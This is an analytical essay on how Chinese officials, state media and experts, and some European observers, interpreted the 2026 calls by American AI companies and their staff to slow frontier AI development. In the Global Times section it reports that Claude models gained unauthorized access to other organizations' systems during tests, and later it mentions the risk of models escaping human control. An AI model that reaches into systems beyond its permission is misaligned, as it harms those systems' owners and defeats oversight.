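The blogger distinguishes between the companies more carefully than any state media commentary did that autumn. But in the blogger's summary, *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to lead an international effort, when it actually asked the government to "support" one. OpenAI's endorsement did mention work led by the US government, which may explain the mistake. The difference is large for a Chinese reader, and the blogger ends by asking who would have their hand on the brake.

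A week later Fortune's Chinese edition translated an American report on the petition (Nolan, 2026) as *AI行业一众领军人物呼吁美国政府调控AI发展节奏*. Chinese businesspeople could read there that the signers did not want a pause and that some experts favoured verified mutual limits, as in nuclear arms control, though a translation does not show how Chinese observers interpreted the petition. Chinese officials who did not mention the staff in September could easily have known about them.

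### Conditions for talks

On 30 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published a post titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the account often signals official thinking. The Chinese and US governments were then preparing talks on AI before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington.

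The post said the United States must prove that its AI companies are subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits before substantive talks could begin. It accused Claude of covertly monitoring users, and described American proposals for control as a national strategy to make China accept "an order partly defined by American companies".

The post demanded steps that could be verified, as a government that distrusts warnings should. The demand also pointed to a real gap. California and New York had passed safety laws, but no federal law required American developers to undergo audits, and OpenAI itself had asked Congress in June for yearly outside audits. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) later set out principles for AI legislation and listed steps Anthropic had voluntarily taken towards them. Chinese officials could reasonably reply that Anthropic could reverse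 those steps and that the principles were not law.

The condition was also a useful bargaining position for Beijing. China could postpone talks until Washington regulated its companies, while presenting itself as the side that wanted rules.

### Amodei's essay of 12 September

Company leaders made the September calls after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Coxon, who had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, said the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

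Four days later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must improve its models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He expected progress to keep feeling fast. His plan had three parts, and Anthropic committed to only the first, offering outside evaluators the same kind of access as its own employees, permanently.

*What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reports that the leaders of rival companies answered within hours. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing, and in the evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind and is Alphabet's chief scientist, called the direction correct. Mok thought the messages came so quickly that they "almost seem coordinated", though he did not want to dismiss the leaders' sincerity.

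Chinese commentary ignored the staff partly because, by the evening of 12 September, the management of four companies was asking for a slowdown too. That left little reason to see the employees as dissenting, at least on whether to slow down. A year earlier, a careful observer had to separate employees from management, because none of the three chief executives who had signed the extinction statement would sign the red lines call.

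In the essay, Amodei also urged the US government to block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of foreign data centres. He wanted the democracies' lead to be as large as possible, yet wrote that worldwide pacing would need China's cooperation.

### The ministries' replies

On 14 September, after three American executives had warned about AI, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun took a question on the subject. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) quotes Guo as saying that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition serve no one's interest, which sounds like a dismissal of the warnings.

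The Chinese version differs from the English. *外交部：散播威胁叙事只会干扰AI全球治理进程* (朱 and 王, 2026), a report for CCTV, describes the question as being about American AI companies that call China's AI development a threat to the United States. Guo's phrase in Chinese is closer to "spreading threat narratives". The threat was China, so Guo was probably objecting to how Amodei had described China, not to the idea that AI is dangerous. A reader who had only the English could misunderstand Beijing's position on AI risk.

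Guo did not say whether the executives were sincere, so the reply does not fit any of the three readings well. But when the reporters described the question, they presented one man's essay as the view of "American AI companies".

The Commerce Ministry went further and called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), which takes the remark from the Global Times. Stan points out that this treated a personal blog post as White House policy. The post was a poor guide to White House policy on slowing down. The day after it appeared, Trump dismissed people who warned about AI as negative forces and said he wanted the United States to go on leading China.

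Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher in Shenzhen, made the best case for treating the company as part of the state. Liu told the Global Times that once an AI company describes its technology as decisive for national security, it stops being an ordinary company and becomes "strategic infrastructure". Chinese military analysts had drawn a similar connection between DeepMind and American power after AlphaGo, and Anthropic's language about China now gives them a better reason to do so.

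### The Global Times articles

The Global Times, a state newspaper, published several reports that week that differed in how they treated the warnings. On 14 September Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, accepted that the danger was real. Chen listed recent incidents that the companies had disclosed, including four in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests, and wrote that no winner of the race could escape such risks. Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan, also did not suggest that the companies had invented the danger, and blamed Washington's anxiety about China for pushing safety aside.

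The tone had changed two days later. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) explained why American executives wanted to slow down while the speaker of the House of Representatives said there could be no moratorium. The experts it cited said both camps wanted to contain China. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no company would actually slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

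This is the least testable version of the strategy reading, because American companies and politicians are assumed to be carrying out a plan when they agree and to share a deeper aim when they publicly disagree. Ma's prediction is more useful because outsiders can eventually check whether the companies slowed down.

On 18 September Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) made the fullest case, arguing that a company that believed in slowing down would act on that belief. It noted that Anthropic planned to raise $100 billion from its share sale, that Amodei's essay came out a day after news of the plan, and that the company had signed computing deals worth $35 billion and $45 billion with two suppliers and more than $100 billion with Amazon. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra that month. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, concluded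 that the leaders wanted to turn a short-term advantage into permanent rules.

The spending is fair evidence, but less damning than it looks. Anthropic needs computing power to serve its customers as well as to train new models, so a company could buy a lot of it and still develop new capabilities more slowly. The contracts do make a slowdown more expensive, because the company has to pay whether or not its revenue keeps growing.

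### Whether a lead and chip controls are compatible with pacing

Amodei's argument depends on the idea that a company can slow down without being overtaken only if it is well ahead. Chip controls give the leader more time by holding the follower back.

Some invented numbers show that this works. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and cut their speed to half, while Chinese companies carry on at the full American pace. The gap shrinks by half a month every month, so it lasts a year. In that year the Americans make six months' progress instead of twelve, and so gain six months for safety work. Now suppose chip controls hold the Chinese companies to three-quarters speed. The gap lasts two years, and the Americans gain twelve months. In general, a lead of L months lasts

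L / (c − s) months,

where s is the American speed and c the Chinese speed, both as fractions of the original American pace. If c is no greater than s, the gap never closes.

Amodei is therefore right about a slowdown that the democracies undertake by themselves. But it is unclear how much of the lead he is willing to use up. According to a Reuters report that Chen cites, Amodei thought any slowdown should be limited to preserving the American lead. If he meant only that the Americans should stay ahead, they can use most of the lead for safety. If he meant that the lead should not shrink, they can slow down only as much as the controls have already slowed China.

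From Beijing, the second version looks like a plan to slow China first. *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026), which summarizes Guardian interviews, reports that some analysts already see the chip controls as a slowdown that the United States is forcing on China.

China's objection is even stronger if the plan becomes worldwide. A shared pace would freeze the gap, so China would be accepting second place after its negotiating partner had tightened controls to widen that gap. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told the Guardian that China regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and would not endanger it after years of narrowing the gap.

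Beijing could still accept such terms. A fixed gap is better for China than a growing one, and a government that feared losing control of AI more than coming second might take the offer. But it would want something in return, most obviously chips. When American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in 2024, the Chinese side hoped to get export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which calls such an exchange "chips for safety". An American lead would be easier to reconcile with worldwide pacing if Washington were willing to trade the controls for inspections, but Amodei wanted it to keep them and tighten enforcement.

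The Chinese critics' accusation that the slowdown is a scheme to contain China makes sense only if the slowdown is a pretence or if China has to slow down too. Qi reports that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models is only 2.7 percent. If the gap is that small and only American companies really slowed down, China would soon be in front. Amodei seems to have seen the same risk from the American side, since he told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down.

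A lot therefore depends on whether the American companies slow down in a way outsiders can confirm. Anthropic's offer to evaluators could help only if Chinese officials had reason to trust the evaluators.

### Chinese experts and engineers

Observers could reject Amodei's terms and still share his worries. In the week after the essay, China published the third edition of its AI safety governance framework. It covers autonomous agents, cybersecurity threats from frontier models and recursive self-improvement, the main concern in the July petition. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organization, told the Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government had "more common ground than people might assume". Wagner treated Amodei's concern as sincere, so his view is close to the company reading.

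The framework is better evidence of what Chinese officials worry about than anything the ministries told reporters, because regulators write it for companies to follow. It isn't evidence that American employees influenced those officials, since such a document takes months to prepare and this one had two earlier editions.

According to the issue lists of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, the 10 September brief covered a Chinese regulator's warning about loss of control and biological risks. The next brief, on 23 September, covered "Pacing the Frontier" together with the new framework and the coming talks. Chinese safety specialists were clearly following the American debate, although the state newspaper's experts focused on share sales.

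Chinese engineers were often angrier than the officials. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post by DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu that spread widely in mid-September. Liu wrote that he trusted neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI to everyone, and compared Anthropic controlling it to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Most of the comments Zhang found on Chinese technology forums supported Liu.

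Yet Liu described his position much as the American signers described theirs. If he slowed down, he wrote, other companies would build the same models anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Like the signers, he was speaking as an individual. He wrote under his own name on a personal blog, and DeepSeek neither supported the post nor asked him to remove it. An American official who read it as DeepSeek's policy would make the same mistake as a Chinese official who read a staff petition as OpenAI's policy.

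Zhang attributes the distrust to political analysts in Beijing missing how sincerely some Americans hold their beliefs, and how much those Americans quarrel with each other. The analysts study American companies' finances and opinion polls, and often look for a coordinated plot against China. One well-travelled Chinese man who works near the industry could hardly believe that Amodei supported chip controls simply because of his commitment to democracy.

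Observers who expect a plot can interpret even a resignation as publicity. In signaling theory, a resignation is a stronger signal than a signature, but Zhang reports that Coxon's resignation frightened many Americans while it met with scepticism in China.

On 2 December senior Chinese advisers returned to the subject at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who directs a national laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's strategic advisory committee for AI, said that "development is paramount", according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on the South China Morning Post. Gao wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy without holding the technology back. In Faisal's account, he disagreed with the Americans about policy but did not accuse them of hypocrisy.

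*Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) presents the speakers as answering the two companies' chief executives. Its headline also describes China's advisers as its leaders. Gao's committee seat gives the remark some official weight, but other prominent Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, had signed the call for enforceable red lines a year earlier.

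### The US–China talks on AI

After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the Chinese and US governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) explains that this was expected to end a two-year freeze. Researchers at Fudan University (2026) thought the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising. On 1 June the Party newspaper, People's Daily, also welcomed cooperation, but the title of Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026) indicates that the welcome was qualified.

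At the previous talks, held in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted to discuss chips. The Carnegie Endowment concludes that the talks made no meaningful progress, but Concordia AI credits them with leading to a later agreement.

The new dialogue was slow to take shape. In July Chinese officials were still asking what was on the agenda, partly to decide whom to send. As the September summit approached, the former US diplomat Jay Kimmel found details scarce and trust low on both sides. Trump called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax" that month, which gave Beijing little reason to expect an American offer on pacing.

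Just before the summit, Hyams (2026) wrote in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* that leaders of the biggest AI companies would join Trump and Xi at the White House. Hyams sits on the board of Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC that some OpenAI employees fund, and wanted the two countries to treat safety as a shared priority. A Chinese official who can question a chief executive has much less need to infer company policy from a list of signatures. The hosts' plan also made it easier to see the companies as part of the American side.

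The summit does not appear to have produced a limit on frontier AI. Three weeks later, the headline of Concordia AI's brief was still about the next steps in the talks, and by the end of October the brief's subject was new Chinese export controls on AI. In December, Gao and the other advisers in Hong Kong firmly rejected a slowdown, which they probably would not have done if their government had just agreed to one.

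### Europe and Britain

The French review Le Grand Continent printed the full text of Amodei's essay on the day he published it. In *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, Puel (2026) asked whether Anthropic's chief executive was changing his doctrine. This is a tentative company reading, since it treats the essay as a statement of what the company wants. Amodei had changed half of his doctrine. By September he wanted his own industry to slow down, but his policy on China was much the same as in May, when Anthropic had asked Washington to keep the United States one to two years ahead of it.

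Steven Murdoch, a professor at University College London, was more critical of Anthropic. Fudan University, citing the Guardian, reports that he thought the company defined safety narrowly and was flexible about work for national security agencies. The Fudan researchers used his criticism to support their reading of the calls as strategy, but it doesn't quite do so, because a company can define safety too narrowly and still sincerely fear losing control of its models.

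European governments had their own reasons to be wary of Amodei's argument that democracies should lead in AI, even though most of them are democracies. The American order of 12 June covered all foreigners, including those from allied countries. Ten days earlier, Anthropic had added new members, including NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, to a programme that shares a powerful model with organizations defending against cyberattacks. An official in Brussels could conclude that the United States holds the democratic lead and can shut Europeans out at short notice.

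A freelance policy adviser's letter to Singapore's The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), asked how Western democracies would respond to Amodei, leaving China aside. It cited research in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. The research was about the public rather than leaders, as the letter acknowledges, but elected leaders have to take some notice of voters.

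It isn't clear that any British or European official publicly relied on the warnings of company staff. The 21 national leaders who joined the European Commission in calling for mandatory testing that September could have done so without knowing about "Pacing the Frontier". Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, was criticizing the companies' owners and executives when he complained about the power a handful of men have over AI.

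The Commission also has less need than Beijing to infer what the companies would accept, because the AI Act already binds them. Staff comments are most useful to a European regulator as a guide to what to investigate. For example, an inspector could start by asking about the July statement by Nicholas Joseph of Anthropic that models were designing and analysing experiments.

Britain has no comparable law and depends more on the companies' goodwill, so its officials have more reason to wonder what the companies would agree to. The officials can usually ask the companies, as the Chinese experts did in Geneva in 2023.

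### The readings compared

The table applies the three readings to executives' statements as well as to staff signatures, because most of these observers wrote only about executives.

| Date in 2026 | Observer | Standing | Whom they discussed | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June | Yao and colleagues, Fudan University | University research centre | Anthropic and its executives | Strategy, mainly commercial |
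| 29 July | Blogger on Huxiu | Private technology media | Staff, by company, and executives | Company for most, dissent for Meta |
| 30 August | Yuyuan Tantian | Account affiliated with the state broadcaster | American companies, above all Anthropic | Strategy, national |
| 12 September | Puel | French review | Amodei | Company, put as a question |
| 13 September | Liu Shengyu | DeepSeek researcher, writing personally | Anthropic and OpenAI | None clearly; distrusts both companies |
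| 14 September | Guo Jiakun | Foreign Ministry spokesperson | American companies, in the question | None; objects to the portrayal of China |
| 14 September | Commerce Ministry, as quoted by Stan | Government ministry | Amodei's essay | Strategy, national |
| 14 September | Chen | State newspaper | Politicians, companies and Amodei | None; accepts the danger, criticizes the race |
| 16 September | Qi | State newspaper | Executives and politicians | Strategy, national |
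| 18 September | Global Times | State newspaper | Executives and their companies | Strategy, commercial and national |
| 21 September | Gabriel Wagner | Concordia AI | Amodei | Close to company |
| 2 December | Gao Wen | Government adviser | Calls to slow down | None; disagrees on policy |

Only the blogger reads the calls as dissent, and only in Meta's case. The most common reading is that they are strategic, but it appears mostly in state media and in the weeks around the summit, when Beijing had most to gain from casting doubt on American motives. Newspapers also choose which experts to quote, so five analysts agreeing in the Global Times would not show that most Chinese analysts agree.

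Little is known about what Chinese officials think in private. People familiar with their views told Bloomberg that officials were increasingly anxious that someone could use Anthropic's Mythos model as a weapon against China, and that they wondered why the company denied them access to it for normal purposes. Officials who thought Anthropic's warnings were only marketing would have less reason to be anxious. But a government can believe that an American model is a formidable hacking tool and still doubt that it could escape human control, the risk that worried the employees who signed in July.
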